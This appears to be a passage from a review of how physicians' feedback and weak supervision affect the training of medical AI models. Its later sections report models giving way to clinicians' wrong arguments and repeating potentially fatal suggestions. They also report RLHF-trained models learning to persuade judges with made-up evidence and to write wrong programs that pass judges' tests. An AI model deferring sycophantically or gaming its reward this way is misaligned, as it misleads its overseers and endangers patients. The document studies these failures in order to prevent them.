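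The numbers are also small. The study found no statistically significant improvement after editing, but this doesn't show whether the apparent decline was real. If edits that changed the quality were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still occur about 5% of the time. The result is a reason to test physicians' edits before training on them, but not a reliable estimate of how often such edits do harm.

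### Good edits that make bad training data

Experts may edit a draft even when it is accurate. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or with an AI draft. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the clinicians' final versions. In the passages they replaced, clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it. If a developer treated all these edits as factual corrections, the model could learn to use more cautious wording without becoming more accurate.

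Some edits are correct and important but harmful to train on, because they contain information the model wasn't given. Suppose the model drafts a discharge summary and the physician adds a potassium result that arrived that morning. Any judge would prefer the edited summary. But a model trained to produce it from records without that result would learn to invent laboratory results.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that this is common. They studied 30,000 patient encounters for which an AI product had drafted the note and a clinician had edited it. More than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support.

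They then tested what training on such edits does. Real edits aren't publicly available, so they had GPT-5.5 simulate them by changing AI drafts of hospital summaries to match the summaries clinicians had written. After training on the raw edits, three small models covered more of what the clinicians had included, but their summaries were less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage and avoided most of the loss in faithfulness.

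The experiment trained weak models on simulated edits, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is better than its editors. But it does show that a developer needs to ask the judges whether each edit improved the answer and whether the model had enough information to make the change itself.

### Clinicians' suggestions in conversation

An expert may tell the model what is wrong with an answer and let it write a new one, instead of editing the answer themselves. The new answer can then contain the expert's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that having the model revise its answers took the ophthalmologists less effort than editing them directly but introduced errors.

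In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly clinicians' suggestions change a model's answers. They gave 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations. In some runs the prompt contained only the case, and in others it also contained a clinician's possible diagnoses and suggested next steps, with an instruction for the model to do its own analysis.

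When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. Some of this gain probably came from copying the clinician's list. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis and the suggested steps were poor, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often. The effect ranged from almost nothing for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

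The models also repeated suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. On average, they repeated 32.1% of these in at least one of 20 runs, and 5.3% in more than half of the runs.

Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician argue with the model about the final diagnosis. GPT-4o changed a wrong diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the right one, but it also changed a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering changed a wrong diagnosis about 27% of the time and a right one about 6% or 7% of the time.

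In the earlier example, the model has 90% accuracy, the expert has 80%, and the expert is right in 8 of their 26 disagreements. If the expert argues every time and the model gives way as often as GPT-4o did, the model's accuracy falls to about 80.5%, almost the same as the expert's. If it gives way as rarely as the GPT-5 versions did, its accuracy rises to about 91%. These rates of giving way come from difficult diagnostic cases, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a model can lose most of its advantage over the expert by giving way too often.

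These experiments involved no training, so the effect of a bad suggestion ended with the conversation. That effect could still get into training data if a developer saved the revised answers. An answer the model gives after reading the physician's opinion doesn't independently confirm that opinion, even if the model presents the answer as its own analysis. The developer should therefore save the model's first answer before the expert says anything, and use that answer in the comparison. It may also help to have experts say when they are unsure. In tests with three models, adding a statement that the clinician was uncertain recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading suggestions and kept the benefit of good ones.

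### What joint decisions can show about training

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, on how well people and AI systems make decisions together. Combining the two improved the results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results significantly worse than the AI's alone.

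In an essay published in *JAMA* on August 14, 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla use this finding to argue that physicians who check a better AI's work are likely to make it worse. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI companies, so both could profit if medicine came to rely less on physicians.

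The essay's evidence is somewhat weaker than its conclusion. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. That is a reason to doubt that supervision helps, but it doesn't show that supervision does harm. In one of the comparisons the essay cites, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies still found physicians as good as AI or better.

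Part of this research applies to training. One of the essay's explanations is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. According to the essay, about 75% of studies find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. A physician who overrides a correct answer in the clinic would probably also mark it wrong when labelling data. Experiments on joint decisions can therefore give a developer a rough idea of how many corrections will be mistaken, if the tasks and experts are similar.

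If a physician makes the opposite mistake and accepts a wrong answer from the AI, the team does no worse on that question than the AI would have done alone. But if the developer trains on the approved answer, the model becomes more likely to repeat the error.

A clinic often can't filter out physicians' bad overrides before they affect patients, but a developer can check the overrides and train only on the types where physicians are usually right. So a team that does worse than the AI alone may still produce useful training data. A team can also improve on the AI's decisions and produce bad training data. For example, a physician may correct the AI using this morning's potassium result, but a model trained on that correction would learn to copy a decision based on information it didn't have.

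Results from conversations are even harder to carry over, because they can depend on small details of the prompt. In *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, Sayin, Minervini and colleagues gave small models simulated physicians' answers to yes-or-no questions. In one setup, Mistral scored 84% without a physician, 58% with a physician right 70% of the time, and 46% with one right 95% of the time. The example conversations at the start of the prompt seem to have led it to contradict the physician. With different examples, it scored above 70% with the physician who was right 95% of the time. Neither result shows what Mistral would have learned from training on the physicians' answers, because that depends on how many of their mistakes it would have copied.

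## What happens when a strong model copies weaker teachers

Researchers count the mistakes that a model copies by using tasks with an answer key and replacing the expert with a small language model. The small model makes real mistakes, and the researchers can check every one of its labels against the key. In this setup, called weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the student) learns from the labels of a less capable one (the teacher).

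### The experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, which made it a passable but fallible teacher. They had it label new questions, then trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the best performance it could reach. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest.

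To summarise the results, they calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

A student scores 0 if it only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches its ceiling, the accuracy it would get by training on correct labels. In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labelled 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. A newer vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling, or 41.5% of the gap.

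The main experiments covered three kinds of task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Students did worst at reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two chatbot answers a human rater had preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

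Reward modelling is also the task closest to how developers use physicians' preferences. The "correct" labels were the human raters' choices, so the experiment measured how well the student predicted people's preferences and can't show whether the preferred answers were true. Burns and colleagues found ways to improve all three results, including a change to the training loss that makes it easier for the student to disagree with its teacher, but none of their methods worked on every task.

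### Recovering half the gap and still losing accuracy

The PGR formula leaves out the model's accuracy before training. The model from earlier sections starts at 90% accuracy, its physician teachers are right 80% of the time, and it would reach 95% if trained on correct labels. If it scores 87.5% after training on the physicians' labels, it has recovered half of the gap between 80% and 95%, but it is 2.5 points less accurate than before training. It would have to recover at least two thirds of the gap to avoid getting worse.

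This omission made little difference for most of the 2023 student models, because they were raw pre-trained models that did badly on the tasks before further training. The largest models were an exception. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared training on correct labels with putting a few solved examples in the prompt. With five correct examples, the largest models often did about as well as they did after training on the correct labels. If a developer had trained one of these models on weak labels and recovered half of the gap, it would probably have been less accurate than if they had just put five correct examples in its prompt.

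The team also tried prompts in which the teacher had labelled the five examples. For the largest students, this worked at least as well as plain training on the teacher's labels. These comparisons may overstate how well prompting works, since the models' pre-training data probably included similar questions. Medical models have also been trained on a great deal of medical text, so the same caution applies to them.

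In the chess experiments, some students trained on the solutions of much weaker teachers ended up solving fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without this training. The models could already solve some puzzles when given only the preceding moves, because their pre-training text included games by players rated at least 1800, well above a casual player. The training then consisted of five passes through 50,000 puzzles with a teacher's solutions. Since students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, most of the runs that made the model worse would still have counted as small successes on the PGR measure.

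Even correct labels could cause this kind of loss. When the team trained models only on correctly solved easy puzzles, the models improved on the test set as a whole but did no better, or slightly worse, on the hard puzzles than before. This gives some reason to be cautious about collecting labels only for routine cases, where physicians are most reliable.

### Which mistakes the student learns

Comparing the student's answers with the teacher's can reveal copied mistakes. If the teacher is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the student gives the same answer on 88, the student must share at least 8 of the teacher's wrong answers. Burns and colleagues often found this pattern with plain training, on all three kinds of task. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

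Students copied more of their teachers' mistakes as training went on. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its teacher, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping each run when the student was most accurate would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out questions raised PGR by only about 5 points. A developer who has only expert labels to monitor training will therefore tend to stop too late.

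The most useful tests for our purposes kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. In one, the teacher and the student were both simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features for school science questions. The student could use all of these features and the teacher only some, so the student could reproduce every answer the teacher gave. It ended up barely more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels, with as many flipped at random as the teacher had gotten wrong, it became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn.

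They also combined random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some of a teacher's own labels. The student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. If physicians' labels work the same way, collecting more of them will remove only the random errors.

An error is especially easy to learn when a simple cue predicts it. In another test, the researchers put the wrong labels on the longest questions, and students began to reproduce the errors much sooner than when the teacher was an ordinary small model. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to each question giving the teacher's opinion of the answer. The student could then match its training labels by repeating that opinion, and its average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Medical data can contain the same shortcut. If a case description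 includes the referring physician's suspected diagnosis, and the label comes from a physician who usually agrees with it, the model can learn to repeat that diagnosis without using the rest of the description.

These results may be too optimistic about human teachers. Pre-training teaches a large model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including physicians' writing, but doesn't prepare it to imitate a small model. Burns and colleagues expected that human errors would be much easier for future models to imitate than small models' errors were for the large models in their experiments. If so, a model would pick up experts' systematic mistakes faster than the 2023 results suggest.

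A more encouraging result is that training on weak labels made the right answers easier to extract from the model, even though many of those labels were wrong. On a subset of the language tasks, the team trained only a final layer on correct labels. Accuracy averaged 72% when they did this with the original model and 78% when they had first trained the whole model on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. A developer with a modest number of verified labels might therefore get more out of flawed expert feedback by training on the feedback first and the verified labels last, though the team didn't test this with human experts.

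### A bound on the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem that explains why students tend to beat their teachers. It applies to numerical predictions, such as a patient's risk of a stroke. Write $f^*$ for the true values, $t$ for the teacher's predictions and $s$ for the student's predictions after training. The distance between two sets of predictions is their average squared difference, $D(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$. The theorem is then

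$$D(s, f^*) \le D(t, f^*) - D(s, t).$$

The last term is the misfit, which is how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels after training. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.06, the student's error is at most 0.14.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The student must find the best fit to the teacher's predictions, measured by squared error over the whole population of cases. The predictions it can choose from must form a convex set, which means a weighted average of any two of them is also available. The set is convex if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. The set must also contain the true values.

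Under these conditions, the student ends at the point in the set closest to the teacher. The angle between the line from the student to the teacher and the line from the student to the truth must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher, so the student wouldn't have been at the closest point. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem, since the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth.

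A second version of the theorem allows for a limited number of labels and a student that can't represent the truth exactly. It adds error terms to the bound. The terms that depend on the number of labels shrink only with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

Neither version of the theorem includes the starting model's error. If that error was 0.10, the theorem still guarantees only that the error after training is at most 0.14, so the model could get worse by 0.04. In the most common case, where the student can use any linear combination of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the inequality becomes an equality, and the student's error rises to exactly 0.14. The student can't reproduce 0.06 of the teacher's 0.20 error, but it learns the remaining 0.14 completely. Its better starting point makes no difference, because the best fit to unlimited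 labels is the same wherever training starts.

The bound would rule out degradation only if the misfit were at least 0.10, meaning that the student couldn't learn half of the teacher's error. The developer can measure the misfit without knowing any right answers, by comparing the trained model's answers with the experts' labels. But measuring the experts' error and the starting model's error requires a reference standard.

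Real training is usually much shorter than the theorem assumes, so the model keeps some of what it knew. A developer can therefore hope for better than 0.14, but can't work out from the theorem how much better.

### Learning chess from players who make different mistakes

Charikar and colleagues model the teacher as a single set of predictions, but developers usually collect feedback from many experts who don't all make the same mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with chess. They trained small language models from scratch on records of human games from the website Lichess, including only players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character of the game record, without being told the rules or which moves were good.

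Two models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform those players.

The two successful models did this well only at a low sampling temperature. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of output is. At temperature 1, a model that has learned its data perfectly plays each move as often as the human players did. Its average result is an average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near 0, it nearly always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

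Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 20% make each of three different blunders. A model that imitates them plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move every time, even though most players blunder.

Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by having a strong chess program judge the moves of the model with the 1000 limit. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. One would expect this pattern if lowering the temperature helped mainly by preventing occasional blunders.

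If the players make the same mistake, the vote has the opposite effect. When 60% choose one blunder and 40% choose the best move, the model plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 but almost never at a low temperature. The same would happen with the Korean prescriptions from earlier, in which 58% of the patients aged 80 or over who didn't qualify for the lower dose of apixaban got it anyway. A model that imitated those prescriptions perfectly would give these patients the right dose 42% of the time at temperature 1 and hardly ever near 0.

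This may also explain why the third model failed to beat its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player isn't just a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. Stronger players would then make fewer idiosyncratic errors for the vote to remove, and their remaining errors would come from things none of them understand. Consistent with this, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. But the researchers compared only three datasets, and they could measure variation only in positions that many games shared, which leaves out most of the middle game.

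One theoretical result is that if each expert is right within one field and guesses at random outside it, a model trained on all of them can be right in every field, because the random guesses cancel out. But real specialists are more likely to share some outdated beliefs about other fields than to guess at random, and those shared errors wouldn't cancel out.

The chess models started with no knowledge of the game, so the study didn't test what happens when a model is already stronger than its teachers, such as one that plays at 1800 and then trains on the games of 1300-rated players. If majority voting is the right explanation, that model would probably fall towards 1500, which is still better than its teachers but much worse than where it started.

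### Starting knowledge, skewed cases and long training

Later theory has examined what the student learned before the teacher trained it. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analysed a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher could learn only the easy part. A student that had already learned the hard part in pre-training could learn the easy part from the teacher without losing the hard part, so it ended up better than both the teacher and the student before this training. A medical equivalent might be a model that has already learned a great deal about kidney disease and learns from a hospital's physicians how to write up a referral.

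In a simpler setting, Moniri and Hassani found that the type of mistake also matters. They studied ridge regression, which fits a line to data with a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty is too small, it fits noise in its training data, and a student can correct for this with its own penalty. But the student can never do better than a teacher whose penalty is too large, which makes its predictions too close to zero. The comparison with people is loose, but it suggests that a model could more easily smooth out the judgements of physicians who read too much into a few memorable cases than recover distinctions that all of the physicians ignore.

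A student may also fail to surpass its teacher when the teacher learned from a different mix of cases than the ones it labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels. A teacher that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and so mislabel a cow on sand. In their analysis, such unusual pictures make up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the teacher's training data and a share $\eta_u$ of the pictures it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows.

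Because the difference is squared, a large mismatch matters far more than a small one. Going from 5% to 10% gives 0.0025, while going from 5% to 45% gives 0.16, 64 times as much. A dermatologist who learned mostly from pictures of light skin and then labels pictures from a clinic where most patients have dark skin would have a large mismatch. Developers are likely to create such mismatches on purpose, because it makes sense to spend experts' time on unusual cases that are difficult for the model.

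Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked at how the student changes over the course of training. In their mathematical model, the student's expected error after $T$ steps has a bound of the form

$$w_T D_0 + (1 - w_T) D_\infty,$$

apart from a term that vanishes for large models. Here $D_0$ is the error at the start and $D_\infty$ is a floor that depends partly on the teacher's systematic bias. The weight $w_T$ shrinks with every step, so the bound moves away from the starting error and towards the floor. The part of the floor that comes from the bias grows with its square, which means that doubling the bias makes it four times as large.

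The theorem assumes that the student's error starts above the floor, so it covers students that can improve. A model that already outperforms its experts may start below the floor. Putting that starting point into the same formula gives a bound that rises during training. The error itself may not rise, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect improvement.

In Yao and colleagues' simulations, students with a good starting point quickly surpassed their teacher and then levelled off. With much longer training, their error slowly rose back towards the teacher's level. This matches the decline in performance that Burns and colleagues saw within a single pass through their reward-modelling data.

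The team also tested real language models, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pre-training. Each version learned to predict which chatbot answers were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a smaller model of the same family. The earliest versions failed to beat their teachers. Later versions succeeded, and results improved for a while before fluctuating without further progress. Success also correlated with how easily a simple classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal state before any training on weak labels. This is consistent with the idea that the student's advantage comes mostly from what it learned in pre-training, which the teacher's labels mainly help bring out.

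### Weak teachers of mathematical reasoning

In the studies so far, the student learned labels, game moves or numbers. Experts can also write out their reasoning, which might be useful even when they make mistakes. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics. The teachers were small models already trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The students were larger models without this training, and they learned by imitating the teachers' complete solutions, right or wrong.

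For one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results depended heavily on the teacher. They include the starting model, so we can see when training made it worse:

| Test | Student before training | Weaker teacher | Student after weaker teacher | Better teacher | Student after better teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.2% | 32.2% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 71.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 25.6% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 34.8% |
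| MinervaMath | 13.6% | 9.9% | 26.8% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% |

On MATH500, the better teacher raised the student's score by 11 points, despite being slightly less accurate than the student. The weaker teacher lowered the student's score by 8.2 points. The run with the weaker teacher still recovered 41% of the gap on Yuan and colleagues' version of the PGR, which uses the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. This is because the teacher was very poor and the student still finished well above it.

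On MinervaMath, even the weaker teacher nearly doubled the student's score. Its solutions probably showed the student how to work through this type of problem, or at least how to present an answer. The teacher got only about one in ten problems right, so it can't have helped by supplying correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised the same student to 38.2% on this test, so the student could do much better than its starting score without any teacher's solutions.

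The researchers also repeated the training with only the solutions that reached the correct answer, which required an answer key. The student then scored 69.2% on MATH500 with the weaker teacher and 79.0% with the better one, close to the 80.2% it reached through reinforcement learning. The wrong solutions had therefore lowered the student's score with the better teacher by almost 8 points. With the weaker teacher, they had made the student worse when the correct solutions alone would have improved it.

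These figures come from one attempt per question, and the smaller differences may be noise. The students had also never been trained to produce long reasoning, which left a lot of room for improvement. A current medical model has usually had such training already. Physicians who write out their reasoning for it may still teach it something about how to approach a patient, but the gains will probably be smaller.

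### Predicting a gain or a loss

A rough calculation can connect these results to expert feedback. In the earlier example, the 80% physician is right in 8 of the 26 disagreements with the 90% model and wrong in 18. Let $u$ be the share of the 8 useful corrections that the model adopts, and $v$ the share of the 18 mistakes. If nothing else changes, its accuracy after training is

$$90 + 8u - 18v$$

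per cent. With a ceiling of 95%, as before, this gives:

| Corrections adopted | Mistakes adopted | Accuracy after training | PGR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 93.0% | 87% | Improved, but held back |
| 60% | 25% | 90.3% | 69% | Almost unchanged and held back |
| 60% | 40% | 87.6% | 51% | Degraded |
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 0% | Degraded to the physician's level |

The model improves only if it adopts mistakes less than 44% as readily as it adopts corrections. That may well happen when the mistakes are random, since they have no pattern to learn. It is much less likely when a simple rule produces the mistakes, as with the low dose for everyone over 80, because that rule may be easier to learn than the correct one. Longer training makes this worse. In several of the experiments, accuracy rose and then fell, which suggests that students learn most of the useful corrections early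 and continue to pick up mistakes afterwards.

As with experts' edits, the requirement gets stricter as the starting model improves. At 95% accuracy, the model would have to adopt mistakes less than about a fifth as readily as corrections. This is probably why training on weak labels looks successful in studies where the student can barely do the task at the start, and why it did harm in chess, where the student already played better than its teachers.

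A developer can estimate $u$ and $v$ for each type of question by training a copy of the model on a small batch of expert feedback, then checking which of its answers change on new questions that have a reference standard.

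## What happens when a model is optimised for expert approval

Training a model for expert approval can teach it mistakes that it could not learn by imitating the experts, because training reinforces whatever answers they approve. For example, physicians may rate an answer highly if it gives a convincing explanation for the wrong dose, even if no physician would have written it.

Training for approval can help at first and do harm later. Take a type of question on which 90 of every 100 answers from the model are right, nine are obviously wrong and one is wrong but very persuasive. A physician approves 80% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and all of the persuasive ones. If each round of training makes an answer more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, the mix changes like this:

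| Rounds of training | Right | Obviously wrong | Persuasive but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 50.9% | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

After two rounds, the model is eight points more accurate, because the physician has rejected most of the obvious mistakes. After ten rounds it has lost nearly all of that gain, and after thirty it is almost always wrong.

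At the start, this physician approves 80% of the right answers and only 19% of the wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* calls the difference between these rates $J$. Here it is 0.61, which should be safe, but $J$ depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Once only the persuasive ones are left, the physician approves every wrong answer, and $J$ falls to −0.2. A developer who checks the raters on the starting model's answers therefore doesn't know how reliable they will be on the trained model's answers.

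### Flipped preferences

Many developers collect preference pairs instead of approvals. Let $p$ be the true preference, the share of well-informed raters who would choose the better of two answers. It can be less than 1, because well-informed people sometimes disagree. Let $e$ be the flip rate, the chance that a rater's mistake reverses the mark. The share of marks that go to the better answer is then

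$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

The Bradley–Terry model from the first section turns this share into a difference between the two answers' scores. With a true preference of 0.80, the results are:

| Flip rate | Observed preference | Score of the better answer minus score of the worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | +0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

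A flip rate of 0.20 weakens the signal without reversing it. The developer needs about four times as many comparisons to detect the preference with the same confidence. The reward model will also score the two answers as closer in quality than they are, because its training data doesn't distinguish mistaken marks from reasonable differences of opinion.

At a flip rate of 0.60, the marks tend to favour the worse answer, and more data makes the problem worse. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 9% chance that most marks favour the better answer by luck. With 1,000, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Optimisation then enlarges the error. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, a model that gave the better answer 90% of the time would give it only about 45% of the time after optimisation.

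A group of experts is rarely wrong more often than right across a whole subject, but it may well be on one class of questions, such as apixaban doses for patients over 80. This can be hard to see in an average. If the flip rate is 0.60 on 10% of the questions and about 0.16 on the rest, the overall rate is 0.20, which looks harmless.

The same factor, $1-2e$, appears when raters mark single answers as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic reward checks, calculates that these errors multiply the training signal by one minus the rate of wrongly approved answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones, which is $1-2e$ if both rates equal $e$.

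However, *Rate or Fate?* found in experiments that wrongly approved answers often did more damage than wrongly rejected ones. A lenient physician who approves 95% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones has the same $J$, 0.6, as a strict physician who approves 65% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the finding holds for physicians, the strict one is the safer rater, despite rejecting 35% of right answers.

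### Too much optimisation of a reward model

The rise and fall in the toy example also appears in real training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models' scores.

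The small reward model's score kept going up. The true score rose at first, then fell. For one method, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, more precisely the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to predict runs with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it.

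Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A developer who pays specialists for a few hundred comparisons may therefore get a reward model that has learned almost nothing.

Random error alone can't explain why the true score fell. If a reward model's score is the true score plus independent random noise, optimisation favours some answers only because noise raised their scores, but the true score still rises. When the noise varies as much as the true score, half of each gain in the reward model's score is real. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from the reward model misjudging answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, it may have learned from answers where longer ones tended to be better, then kept rewarding length after the extra text stopped helping.

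Their comparison of two language models is discouraging for anyone whose model is already very good. The larger model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Two sizes are weak evidence, but the result fits the earlier arithmetic on corrections, where a better starting model left more room for harm than for improvement.

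Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Their formula for the largest possible gain in true score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence from the starting model. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to learn from. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments well, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also held when they added random errors to the labels.

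Neither study tested what happens when the raters share a mistaken belief. In both, the large reward model is right by definition, and the errors added to its labels in the second are random. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and give the example of raters who choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. If physicians had supplied the labels, the "true score" in these experiments would have been the physicians' approval. Accuracy could peak before approval, in which case a developer who stopped training when approval was highest would have a less accurate model than if they had stopped earlier.

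### Learning to persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared approval with accuracy directly on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained the models for approval, then asked people to judge the original and trained models' answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them which version had produced each answer.

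The 35 judges of the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the story and three minutes per question. The ten judges of the programs were engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests. A bonus for correct judgements gave everyone a reason to be careful.

For reading, the team tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot comparison site, and the other was trained on people's judgements of such arguments. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This roughly imitated how the students judged programs, since in a pilot study they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

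| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The judges spent as much time as before, and slightly more on the programs. After training, the reading model's made-up evidence was more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a judge wrote for them.

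As a control, the team also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise in persuasive errors, since the same kind of training worked with a correct reward.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and described serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't recognise a correct answer. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. In their reproduction of the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

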